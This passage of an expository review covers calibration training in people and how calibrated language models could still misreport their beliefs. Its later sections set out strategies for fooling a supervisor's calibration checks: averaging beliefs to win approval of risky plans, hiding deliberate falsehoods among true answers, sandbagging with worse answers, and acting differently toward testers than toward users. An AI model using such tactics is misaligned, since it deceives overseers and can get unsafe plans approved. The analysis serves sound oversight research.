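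The researchers also split the questions into an easy half and a hard half, treating cities of similar size as harder to rank. This let them measure sensitivity to difficulty, which is the rise in a person's average confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones, divided by the rise in accuracy. A value of 1 is ideal.

| Group | Share right | Overconfidence | Calibration term | Sensitivity to difficulty |
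|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Calibration researchers | 75% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration, months after its last session, but its confidence was no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group's. Accuracy across all three groups rose by about 24 points from the hard questions to the easy ones, while the trained group's average confidence rose by only about 7. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warn that the trained group may have been lucky in the difficulty of the test. They estimate that it would be best calibrated on a test where it got 63% right, which is close to the difficulty of this one, and that the untrained group would be best calibrated on an easier test, where it got about 78% right.

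The calibration researchers, who knew that people are usually overconfident, overcorrected. All eight were underconfident. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, but still far from ideal.

Training did seem to make people more careful about claiming certainty. Untrained people stated 100% confidence for 22% of their answers and were right on 85% of those. Trained people did so for 10% and were right on 96% of those.

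### Lower confidence or better self-monitoring

A general drop in confidence can look like a new skill if the test is hard. Suppose a person states 75% confidence on every question and correctly answers 60% of the hard ones and 85% of the easy ones. If training lowers her confidence to 65% throughout, the gap between her confidence and her accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 5 on the hard questions but grows from 10 to 20 on the easy ones. An experimenter who uses only hard questions will conclude that the training worked.

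Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, happened to test both situations. They studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course gives repeated calibration tests with feedback and teaches two techniques:

- **The equivalent bet.** The analyst imagines winning $1,000 either if her answer is right or if a wheel stops on a winning section whose size equals her stated confidence. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise her confidence. If she prefers the wheel, she should lower it. She stops when she has no preference.
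- **The premortem.** She assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts her answer or her confidence.

The course used general-knowledge questions on many subjects. Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts before and after the course on the populations of large cities. In one task, the analysts judged 20 statements true or false and stated their confidence. In the other, they gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

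The analysts started out overconfident about their ranges, and training reduced this bias by 1.17 standard deviations of the individual changes. On the true-or-false questions they started out underconfident, and training made them more underconfident, by 0.37 standard deviations. Averaged over the two tasks, their bias fell from 21 points to 1, but this is because opposite errors on the two tasks cancelled, so the low average doesn't show that the analysts were well calibrated.

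Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence without improving the analysts' ability to monitor their own knowledge, because better monitoring should have raised confidence where it was too low. They also note that improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other, with a correlation of −0.06 for the size of the error. This second argument is weaker, because 20 questions give only a rough measure of one person's calibration, and that noise can hide a real correlation. The study also had no untrained control group, so practice or differences between the two sets of questions could explain part of the change.

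The course may have caused the shift. It warns about overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and teaches people to start with extremely wide ranges. In the premortem, people look only for reasons to doubt an answer.

### A warning that carries over to eyewitness memory

A single sentence can produce much of the same effect. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, showed students a film clip of about three minutes and then gave them 50 general-knowledge questions. Two days later, 96 students returned to answer 50 questions about the clip. On the first page, one group read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge test, a second group read only that most people are overconfident, and a third group received no feedback.

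Students were overconfident about what they had seen by 17 points without feedback and by an average of 6 points with it. Overconfidence was 2 points after the personal message and 10 after the general one, but this difference was only marginally significant. The general message contained no information about a student's own performance, so it could not have taught students which of their memories to trust.

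Feedback had no effect on resolution, and the students' calibration scores did not improve either. However, the confidence scale had 16 levels, so each student gave about three answers per level, and sampling error could have hidden a moderate improvement in calibration.

Bornstein and Zickafoose also suggested giving witnesses a general-knowledge test and trusting the confident statements of very overconfident people less, because courts often can't establish what a witness really saw. A supervisor who has a model's record only on checkable questions is in a similar position. The correlation between people's overconfidence about general knowledge and their overconfidence about a witnessed event was 0.34 in a first experiment with 117 students and 0.17 in the second. Overconfidence about general knowledge therefore accounted for at most 12% of the variation in overconfidence about the event,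 too little to predict much about any one witness.

### From general knowledge to a professional subject

Babadimas, Matthew Welsh, Steve Begg and colleagues at the University of Adelaide tested whether general training helps in a technical field. Their 54 participants, petroleum engineering students and recent graduates, answered each question with a range that they were 80% sure contained the right answer.

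After a first general-knowledge test, 25 participants received a document with their results, an explanation of overconfidence and advice to give wider ranges. The other 29 received no feedback. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

In the study by Babadimas and colleagues, the comparison with the control group gives no evidence that training carried over to petroleum engineering. On that test, 50% of the trained group's ranges contained the answer, and the untrained control group also scored about 50%. The trained group's score on general knowledge had risen from 42% to about 59%, so about half of the improvement seems to have carried over if 42% is the baseline. The control group is the better baseline because it shows how people do on the petroleum engineering test without training. With so few participants, the study could have missed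 a modest effect.

They suggest that participants did not recognise that a lesson about general knowledge also applied to their own field, although the questions had the same format. If so, a reminder to use the training might be enough to make it carry over, but they did not test one. More than half of the participants had previously taken a course that covered calibration, but they were no better calibrated than the rest.

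A study of football forecasts was slightly more encouraging. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training, which took less than 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and the Brier score. The training was generic, so the result suggests some transfer between subjects. The researchers compared students matched on similar characteristics, which cannot rule out other differences, and they describe the result as only a proof of concept.

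### Learning about the subject and learning about oneself

Teaching people more about the subject has a different effect from training their calibration. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared the two on one task. In the study, 84 students with little knowledge of art viewed 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of personal advice. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

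| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Resolution term, hard slides | Resolution term, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 4.9 → 2.3 points | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

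Feedback on calibration reduced students' overconfidence, mainly because they used 0% and 100% less often, but it did not improve resolution. On the easy slides, it left them slightly underconfident, and the reduction in overconfidence was not significantly larger than in the group with no training.

The lecture clearly improved resolution on the hard slides, where accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. But confidence rose at least as much as accuracy, and on the easy slides it rose more, so overconfidence nearly tripled. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented its rules as more reliable than they were. They compare this with a 1965 experiment by Oskamp, in which clinical psychologists and students became more confident but hardly more accurate as they read more about one patient.

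Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and resolution are separate skills that need separate training. This is supported by an earlier experiment in which Benson and Önkal had people forecast football games and gave some of them feedback on their calibration and others on their resolution. Calibration feedback improved calibration, but resolution feedback improved neither skill. A forecaster can learn from a low resolution score that she can't distinguish likely wins from unlikely ones, but not what to look for.

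### Professions with and without prompt feedback

Some people become well calibrated without taking part in an experiment. In a research summary reproduced on the blog Daily Speculations, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips report that weather forecasters with several years of experience are quite well calibrated, while people in most other studies are poorly calibrated. Kelly and Mandel also count experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors as exceptions. Other studies they review found that physicians were overconfident in their diagnoses, oncologists in their predictions of clinical trial results, and company executives in their predictions of markets.

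The usual explanation is feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player learns within minutes whether she made her contract. A physician may never hear whether a patient she sent home became ill. Feedback fits the list of professions, but the professions also differ in other ways. Weather forecasters answer the same kind of question every day, and Stone and Opel note that meteorology, unlike most of medicine and clinical psychology, explicitly trains people in calibration.

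Experiments that supply prompt feedback give the explanation less support. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two such experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another also received a score based on their confidence and, after each block of questions, a report on their overall over- or underconfidence. Neither group became better calibrated. These are by far the largest laboratory experiments described here, and their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that prompt, repeated feedback is enough to improve calibration.

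The difference may lie in how people receive the feedback. Martin and Mandel note that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with an experienced instructor. According to Stone and Opel, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff spent five to ten minutes after every session of their 1980 experiments discussing each person's results with them. But the one-page message in the eyewitness study reduced overconfidence without an instructor, so this can't fully explain the difference.

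The effect of feedback also seems to depend on how well it suggests a person has done. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions. When Stankov and Crawford told people which of their answers on a vocabulary test were right, overconfidence increased, presumably because people had done better than they expected. Learning their results may therefore raise or lower people's confidence without making it more accurate.

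Intelligence analysts also don't fit the explanation well. They rarely get prompt or complete feedback, yet when Mandel and Barnes analyzed more than 2,000 of the analysts' forecasts, they found underconfidence, not overconfidence. The underconfidence was greatest where analysts were likely to be held most accountable for their forecasts.

Quick feedback on a stable kind of question probably helps professionals' calibration, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from those of training, practice and the nature of the work. A well-calibrated weather forecaster may not be well calibrated about anything else. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier work in which calibration did not carry over easily from one judgment task to another.

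### Training in forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that brief training can help outside the laboratory comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised test of the project's training. Each year, the forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

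The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates, to revise forecasts as evidence arrived and to watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and resolution.

In the first year, the average Brier score was 0.21 for untrained forecasters and 0.19 for trained ones. These are half the published figures, to match the scale used here. Over the four years, training improved the score by between 6% and 12%. In every year, trained forecasters were more accurate at the beginning and end of the tournament, so the benefit lasted for months. Chang and colleagues cite two other analyses of the project, by Mellers and colleagues and by Moore and colleagues, which found that training reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and resolution.

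This goes beyond what most laboratory training has achieved, but it is not clear which part of the training worked. In the first year, some forecasters instead learned to challenge assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and that course helped just as much. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, which accounted for part of their advantage in the first and third years. In the final year, forecasts explained by comparison with similar past events tended to be better, but the forecasters chose when to use that method, and it may suit easier questions.

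The training was also designed for the kind of question used to test it, since people learned to look up base rates for political events and were then asked to forecast political events. Their better resolution may come from knowing how to forecast such events, much as the art history lecture improved resolution in Stone and Opel's experiment. The tournaments show that the training carried over to new questions about world affairs, but not that it would help with questions about medicine or the forecasters' private lives.

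They also test whether experience improves accuracy without training. Forecasters could see their own scores and how they ranked against others. Yet in the second year, untrained people who had already competed for a year were no more accurate on average than untrained newcomers. Both groups had an average Brier score of about 0.195. However, each person made only about 90 forecasts in the first year, on questions that could take months to settle.

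### Forecasts that take years

Forecasters learn even less from outcomes when questions take years to resolve. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why a set of such forecasts may also be badly calibrated, even in the forecaster's own view. A forecaster who knows all earlier outcomes each time she makes a forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without those outcomes, she should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she considers the events independent.

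Long-range forecasts may fail this condition for the same reason test questions can. If an economist's forecasts for 2050 all depend on one assumption about growth, an error in that assumption may make nearly all of them wrong, even if she reports her beliefs honestly.

For long-range forecasts, calibration is therefore weaker evidence of whether a person's judgment is good or poor. Kadane and Lichtenstein go further and suggest that training people in calibration may be misplaced.

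None of the training experiments described here used forecasts that take years to resolve, and each season of the Good Judgment tournaments lasted less than a year. Oncologists' overconfidence in predicting the outcomes of clinical trials, which often run for years, suggests that expertise alone does not make people well calibrated on long-range forecasts. It is unknown whether an hour of training would help them.

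### What carries over, and what it implies for models

People most often carry lower confidence from training into a new task. The lower confidence may last for months, and it is often useful because people are usually overconfident on hard questions. A better sense of which answers are right seldom carries over. The eyewitness study measured this directly on a new task and found no gain. People who did improve their resolution, in the art history experiment and probably in the tournaments, had learned something about the subject or how to investigate it.

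Some of the language models described earlier showed the same pattern. The smaller *CALIBER* model improved its calibration on graduate science questions only by lowering its confidence, and GPT-4.1-mini, like the analysts, did not carry its improvement from one task to the other.

The human experiments suggest that in such cases a supervisor should include test questions on which the model was underconfident before training. The model's confidence on those questions should rise if training has improved its self-monitoring. If training has only taught it to sound less sure, its calibration on them will get worse, as it did for the analysts. A test with only hard questions can't distinguish between these two effects of training.

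But the human results don't set an upper limit on what models can learn. People in these experiments received feedback on at most a few thousand judgments, and often only a warning about overconfidence. A model can train on far more answers, and a scoring-rule reward like the one in *Rewarding Doubt* penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence. The larger *CALIBER* model became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones on trivia, which its calibration training had not covered. None of the human experiments here found a comparable gain on an unfamiliar task.

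Models may also have had more to gain from calibration training than people. *GRACE* (2025) reports live competitions in which people and models answered the same questions as clues appeared. People were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated, and the two made different kinds of calibration error. Newer models have replaced those it tested, so the difference in calibration may have changed in size. Even so, a model's errors may not respond to training the way a person's do.

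Participants in the human experiments also had little reason to misreport their beliefs, so the experiments leave out a problem that matters for supervising models. Kelly and Mandel suggest that analysts at work sometimes understate their certainty to avoid blame for mistakes. Calibration training in a setting without consequences would not remove that incentive.

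## How a calibrated model can still misreport its beliefs

If an analyst understates her certainty on every forecast to avoid blame, a calibration check will show that she is underconfident. But a forecaster can misreport in ways that leave calibration intact. The simplest is to coarsen the reports, giving the average of several different beliefs in place of each one.

### Averaging safe plans with risky ones

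Suppose a model proposes 300 plans to a supervisor, who approves every plan that the model rates at least 70% likely to be safe. She later learns whether each plan was safe. The model believes that 150 of the plans are 90% likely to be safe and the other 150 are 50% likely, and these probabilities are accurate. If it reports its beliefs, the supervisor approves 150 plans, and about 15 are unsafe. If it reports 70% for every plan, she approves all 300, and about 90 are unsafe.

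The supervisor will find nothing wrong when she checks the model's calibration. Of the 300 plans rated at 70%, 135 + 75 = 210 are safe, or exactly 70%. The Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for honest reports, but a model with no information beyond the overall share of safe plans would also score 0.21. Unless she knows that a score of 0.17 was possible, she can't tell whether the model is misreporting its beliefs or can't tell which plans are riskier.

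Suppose she gains 3 points for each safe plan she approves and loses 7 for each unsafe one, so she breaks even on plans with a 70% chance of being safe. With honest reports, she earns 135 × 3 − 15 × 7 = 300 points. With averaged reports, she earns 210 × 3 − 90 × 7 = 0, the same as if she approved nothing.

The supervisor could expose the averaging by testing calibration separately on the riskier and safer plans, but only if she can tell them apart herself.

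### Which misreports calibration allows

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, identify exactly which reports an informed expert can make without failing a calibration test. Their expert knows the true probability of each event, makes a forecast in every period, and gains or loses depending on how a decision-maker acts on it. The decision-maker knows only past forecasts and outcomes. As long as the record is calibrated, he treats each forecast as the true probability. Otherwise, he stops following the expert, who incurs a penalty large enough that failing often would leave the expert worse off.

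Write p for the expert's belief and q for her report. Her record is calibrated in the long run if, for every report q that she keeps using,

average of p over the cases reported as q = q.

Because the expert's beliefs are the true probabilities, the share of events that happen among the cases she reports as q approaches her average belief in those cases. Calibration requires that share to be q. To stay calibrated, she must sort her beliefs into groups and report each group's average, but she can choose the groups in any way, even at random. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution of reports a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of beliefs. Jain and Perchet prove the result for processes whose statistical pattern is stable over time.

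Calibration does rule out some misreports. The reports must have the same overall average as the beliefs, and none can be more extreme than the most extreme belief. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with a place where the weather stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time. An honest forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. She can report 60% and 40% instead and stay calibrated, if she uses each number after a suitable mix of wet and dry days, but she fails the test if she reports 100% and 0%.

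The misreports can still be large on individual days. In another of their examples, a financial platform is always either 95% or 5% sure that the market is in a good state, and it benefits when uncertain users spend longer on its site. With suitable payoffs, its best calibrated strategy is to announce only 85% or 15%. When its belief is 95%, it announces 85% eight times out of nine and 15% the other time. Its forecasts remain perfectly calibrated, even though it sometimes tells users that the market is probably bad when it is nearly certain that it is good.

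An expert who wants approvals can group cases about which she holds different beliefs and give each group a single report, so that as many reports as possible just reach the decision-maker's threshold. The table shows the calibrated reports that would get the model the most approvals on the 300 plans at each of three thresholds.

| Supervisor approves at | Model's reports | Plans approved | Unsafe plans approved | Brier score |
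|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% on all 300 | 300 | 90 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 80% on 200, 50% on 100 | 200 | 40 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 90% on 150, 50% on 150 | 150 | 15 | 0.17 |

With honest reports, the supervisor would approve 150 plans at any of these thresholds, 15 of them unsafe. At a threshold of 90%, averaging would therefore not get any more plans approved. But to choose that threshold, she would have to know that the model's highest belief is 90%, because at 91% she would approve nothing.

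Jain and Perchet prove that their expert can earn as much as one who publicly commits in advance to a rule for turning beliefs into reports, a setting economists call Bayesian persuasion. The calibration test replaces the commitment because it ensures that events reported at 70% happen 70% of the time, which gives the decision-maker a reason to believe the report.

One defence of relying on calibrated forecasts is that, for any given forecast, a decision-maker who acts on it does at least as well in the long run as with any other fixed response. For example, when the supervisor hears 70% for every plan, acting on that forecast earns her 0, and so would rejecting every plan. But this defence only compares responses to the same vague reports, and honest reports would have earned her 300.

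A decision-maker who learns from experience instead of testing calibration can do no better at preventing misreporting, and sometimes does worse. In one game Jain and Perchet analyze, the decision-maker responds to each forecast with the action that has worked best after it so far. The expert uses two forecasts consistently for the first half of the game, then swaps their meanings. Because the decision-maker adapts slowly, the expert averages about 2.5 points a round, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

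### When a scoring rule deters averaging

The Brier score does penalize averaging, raising the model's expected loss on each plan by (q − p)², or 0.04 in the example. Whether this deters the model depends on how much it gains from an approval. It could gain if, for example, another part of its training rewarded it whenever a supervisor approved its plan.

Let g be the value of an approval to the model and w the weight on the Brier penalty. If the approval threshold is 70%, raising the report on a 50% plan to 70% gains the model g and adds 0.04w to its expected penalty. If the model does only this, only half of the plans it rates at 70% will be safe, and a calibration check will expose it. To stay calibrated, it must also lower its report on a 90% plan to 70%, which adds another 0.04w to the expected penalty and gains nothing. Averaging therefore benefits the model only if g is greater than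 0.08w.

Suppose an approval is worth 1 point to the model. With a weight of 10, the model gains by averaging. With a weight of 15, it no longer gains by averaging but still gains by overstating the risky plans alone, and the supervisor needs the calibration check to catch that. With a weight of 30, it gains from neither.

No finite weight deters every misreport. If the threshold is t and the weight is w, overstating a belief of p carries a penalty of w(t − p)², which is tiny when p is just below t. At a weight of 30, the model would still overstate any belief between about 52% and 70%. At a weight of 10,000, it would overstate only beliefs between 69% and 70%, which does little harm because a plan that is 69% likely to be safe is almost worth approving.

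The penalty is also weaker if the supervisor can score only some of the plans. If she learns the outcome of a random tenth, the expected penalty is a tenth as large, so she needs ten times the weight. No weight is enough for plans that the model can identify as ones she will never be able to score. If she uses a reward like RLCR, she must increase the reward for correctness along with the Brier penalty, or the model may get a higher reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

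Another approach is to offset the model's stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who care what the decision-maker does with their forecasts. In the example, the supervisor could subtract g from the model's reward for every plan she approves, leaving it only the Brier penalty to minimize. But she has to know g. If g is 1 and she subtracts 0.8, the model still gains 0.2 from each approval. She may not know at all what a language model gains, so her first step should be to remove any training reward for approval.

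### Calibration without knowledge

A model that averages its beliefs knows more than it reports. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing nothing about what she forecasts. She has to choose her forecasts partly at random. If they followed a predictable rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she forecast less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and she would never be calibrated.

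Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out a short proof that randomizing is enough:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rule, possibly a random one, that decides the weather. She could announce the probability it gives for each day, and she would be calibrated.
2. She therefore has a good reply to every rule. By the minimax theorem of game theory, she also has a single randomized strategy that works against every rule, including rules she doesn't know.

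The proof shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 0.1, and a million days for at most 0.01.

A language model under test can rarely use this strategy, because it requires learning each outcome before making the next forecast. The model could instead state its usual accuracy every time, but then its forecasts would have no resolution.

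Ignorance also limits what a model can gain. If the supervisor approves only plans reported as at least 80% likely to be safe, a model that knows only that 70% of its plans are safe will get none approved by reporting 70%. The informed model can get 200 approved. Jain and Perchet conclude that an expert can be credible without knowledge, but that knowledge lets her profit more from misreporting.

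### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, ask whether any test can detect ignorance better than calibration does. In their setup, Alice tests Bob, who claims to be an expert. She wants a test that rarely rejects someone who announces the true probabilities. Such a test is manipulable if Bob, knowing nothing, can randomize his forecasts so that he is likely to pass whatever the outcomes are.

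Bob can manipulate calibration tests and every other test of this kind that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts he made along the way. Choosing at random among such tests doesn't clearly help Alice, because Bob can find a strategy that is likely to pass whichever one she draws.

Their own test requires more from Bob. Before any data arrive, he must hand over a complete theory, which gives a probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never occur. Alice then does the following:

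1. She fixes a list of weather sequences that doesn't depend on Bob's theory, such as all the sequences in which it eventually stops raining for good.
2. For each sequence on the list, she finds a day late enough that Bob's theory makes it very unlikely for the weather to match the sequence up to that day and depart from it later. For the i-th sequence, this probability must be at most 1/2^(k+i), where a higher k makes the standard stricter.
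3. She rejects the theory if, for every value of k, the actual weather matches some listed sequence up to its chosen day without being identical to any sequence on the list.

If Bob's theory is true, the probability of such a match at level k is at most 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + … = 1/2^k. This shrinks to zero as k grows, so a true theory almost surely passes. But whatever random method an ignorant Bob uses, there are weather sequences on which he is certain to fail. Because the list is the same for every theory, Alice will reject almost any theory he might draw if the weather follows the listed sequences closely enough.

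This version needs an infinite record, but Olszewski and Sandroni also give a version that can reject a theory after finitely many days, with a small chance of rejecting a true one. They do not claim that an ignorant expert will probably fail or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they do not recommend using the test. A supervisor who can query a model can use their idea by asking what it would have forecast after events that did not happen. But the theorem is about forecasters who know nothing, so it does not show that an informed model would fail if it averaged its beliefs.

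In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) use a contract instead of a test. Alice pays Bob up front, and he picks the outcome he thinks is least likely. If that outcome occurs, he owes her a penalty. If experts and charlatans differ only in what they already know, no contract that every expert would accept will deter any charlatan. The result changes if an expert can gather more evidence before answering.

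Suppose two outcomes look equally likely, and a pilot study would lower the expert's risk of naming the one that happens from 50% to 37.5%. If he is paid $45 and loses $100 for naming that outcome, he expects to gain $7.50 before the cost of the study, while a charlatan who considers the outcomes equally likely expects to lose $5. A charlatan who is wrongly confident about the outcome would still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan without deterring experts too. The contract also shows only whether Bob can learn, so an expert who passes may still misreport other beliefs.

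### Imitating a calibrated person

Lin and colleagues mention that a dishonest model can also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. Suppose a doctor gives 100 diagnoses with 70% confidence, and 70 are right. A model that copies her diagnoses and her confidence will be calibrated too. But if the model has detected a pattern in the scans that she can't see, and is 95% sure of 50 of the diagnoses and 45% sure of the other 50, then it misreports its belief about all 100 when it states 70% confidence.

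This is a coarsened report, because the model gives the same probability to cases that it can tell apart but the doctor can't. If the model knew only what the doctor would say, its own information would also support 70%, and copying her would be honest. Imitation is therefore mainly a problem when the model knows more than the person it copies.

Copying people's confidence makes a model well calibrated only if its answers are similar to theirs. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer-security quiz but much worse on simple multiplication. Human confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-3 would be right. A model that learns its confidence from its own record of right and wrong answers can't pass a calibration test just by copying people, but it may learn to predict which answers will be marked correct under a faulty answer key.

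### Hiding falsehoods among truths

A model can also use true statements to offset false ones. Evans and colleagues describe a model that assigns 90% probability to ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. It is perfectly calibrated, since nine of the ten are true, but its listeners are slightly misled about the nine and badly misled about the tenth. If the model knows which statement is false, it could have achieved a Brier score of 0 instead of 0.09. Evans and colleagues compare it to a person who is extremely accurate to win trust and then tells one high-stakes lie.

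The same method works at higher confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence. It is 99.9% sure of 991 of them and knows that the other nine are false. About ten answers will be wrong, as its stated confidence implies. Calibration counts every answer equally, so the model can save its nine falsehoods for the questions where they would do the most damage.

If misreports are rare enough, a model can pass a calibration check without compensating for them. If a model is justifiably 99% confident in each of 1,000 answers, it should make about ten errors, with a standard deviation of about three. One deliberate falsehood adds one error, which is too small a change to detect from the total.

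Auditors could instead examine individual answers. If a model misreports once in 1,000 answers on average, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no misreports. Auditors would need to examine about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. They would also have to distinguish it from an honest mistake, since a wrong answer given with 99% confidence could be either.

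Evans and colleagues make a similar point about falsehoods in general. Measuring a falsehood rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of test inputs, which is impractical without some automation. But if automated testers behave differently from people, an AI system could be truthful with the testers and lie to its users. A test sample of any size would then miss its misreports.

### Giving a worse answer on purpose

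A model can also hide what it believes without misstating its confidence, by choosing an answer it considers worse. Suppose a supervisor asks a model to find the most serious flaw in each of 100 programs. In each program, the model is 90% sure of one flaw but names another that it considers only 20% likely to be real, and it states its confidence as 20%. About 20 of its answers are right, so it is calibrated.

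Every number the model states matches its belief about the answer it gives, but the model still fails Lin and colleagues' fuller definition of honesty because it doesn't communicate the information it has. It is also dishonest in the narrower sense if it presents its answers as the best it can find.

Calibration error can't reveal this. The expected Brier score is worse with these answers than with the model's best ones (0.16 compared with 0.09), but it can also reward deliberately wrong answers given with 0% confidence, as Damani and colleagues found. The only visible sign is low accuracy, which the supervisor would also see if the task were too hard. Lin and colleagues found that smaller models did so badly on their arithmetic questions that stating 0% every time would have been reasonably well calibrated. A supervisor therefore needs other evidence of what a model can do, such as its accuracy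 on similar questions that give it no reason to hold back.

### Honest reports that are badly calibrated

A model can also fail a calibration check because it is honest. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums and is very confident in them. Suppose it is 95% confident in each of 100 such claims, and only ten are true. If it honestly reports 95%, its stated confidence will be 85 points too high. It would be calibrated if it reported 10% for each claim, but it would then be misreporting its beliefs.

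Training for calibration could therefore teach such a model to misreport, but it might also change the model's beliefs. If the model learns from training that claims of this kind are usually false, its information no longer supports 95%, so a lower number may be honest. Calibration and honesty still conflict only if the model learns what number to state without revising its view of the claims. A calibration check gives the same result in both cases.

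Yona and colleagues propose comparing a model's words with its own certainty instead of with the facts. They sample 20 more answers to each question and treat the share that do not contradict the original as the model's confidence in it. They measure the gap between this and the confidence the original answer's wording conveys. On a scale where 1 is ideal and a model that never hedges scores 0.5, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the other models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. When they asked the models to hedge, the best score was 0.70. The models often hedged on answers they gave consistently and sounded certain about answers they did not.

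Newer models have replaced those, but the distinction between numbers and wording still matters. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, while every reply reads "The answer is X." The number is calibrated, but a user who sees only the sentence will think the model is sure. Yona and colleagues' method can detect this mismatch, but it can't detect a model that consistently gives an answer it knows is false, because the method treats consistency as a sign of belief.

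### Whether good calibration makes dishonesty unlikely

Lin and colleagues knew that a calibrated model could be dishonest, but they argued that this was unlikely for GPT-3. They wrote that if it was well calibrated on diverse questions after fine-tuning, it probably was not misrepresenting its confidence. The idea is that a model that lacks access to its own uncertainty, or habitually distorts it, should be miscalibrated on at least some kinds of question.

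Some of their experiments support this. GPT-3's stated confidence predicted its errors better than a simple formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format, so the model had learned more than obvious signs of difficulty. Showing it 50 examples in the prompt calibrated it almost as well as fine-tuning it on thousands. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-3 was drawing on information it already had about its answers, since 50 examples are too few to teach it much about arithmetic.

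The calibration results were mixed. In the main comparison, GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several right answers, better than the 0.341 for a constant forecast chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant forecast's 0.153, and its average calibration gap was 19.0 points, compared with 8.5 for the constant forecast. Another set of results in the same paper shows a better score of 0.127 on multiplication and division. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the content and format of the questions did not change much between training and testing, so the questions were less diverse than the argument requires.

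A more serious problem is that Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's average accuracy on each type of problem as the training target for its confidence, which ignores differences in difficulty within a type. They point out that this could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100", because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model that matched these targets perfectly would be calibrated, but it would misreport its belief whenever it could tell an easy problem from a hard one of the same type. The training did not reward GPT-3 for making that distinction.

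The argument from calibration to honesty is also weaker for models that misreport carefully. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is honest, a 10% chance that it carelessly overstates its confidence, and a 10% chance that it averages its beliefs to stay calibrated. If the model passes a large and varied calibration test, she can practically rule out carelessness. But an honest model and one that averages its beliefs were equally likely to pass, so the chance of honesty rises only to about 89%, and that of careful averaging to about 11%.

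Diverse questions make careful misreporting harder. The model needs an accurate estimate of its average belief for each kind of question that the supervisor might test separately, and it needs some incentive to misreport. GPT-3 had no stake in how anyone used its confidence in the experiments, so Lin and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable for that model. That conclusion is less reassuring for a more capable model that gains from a supervisor's decisions.

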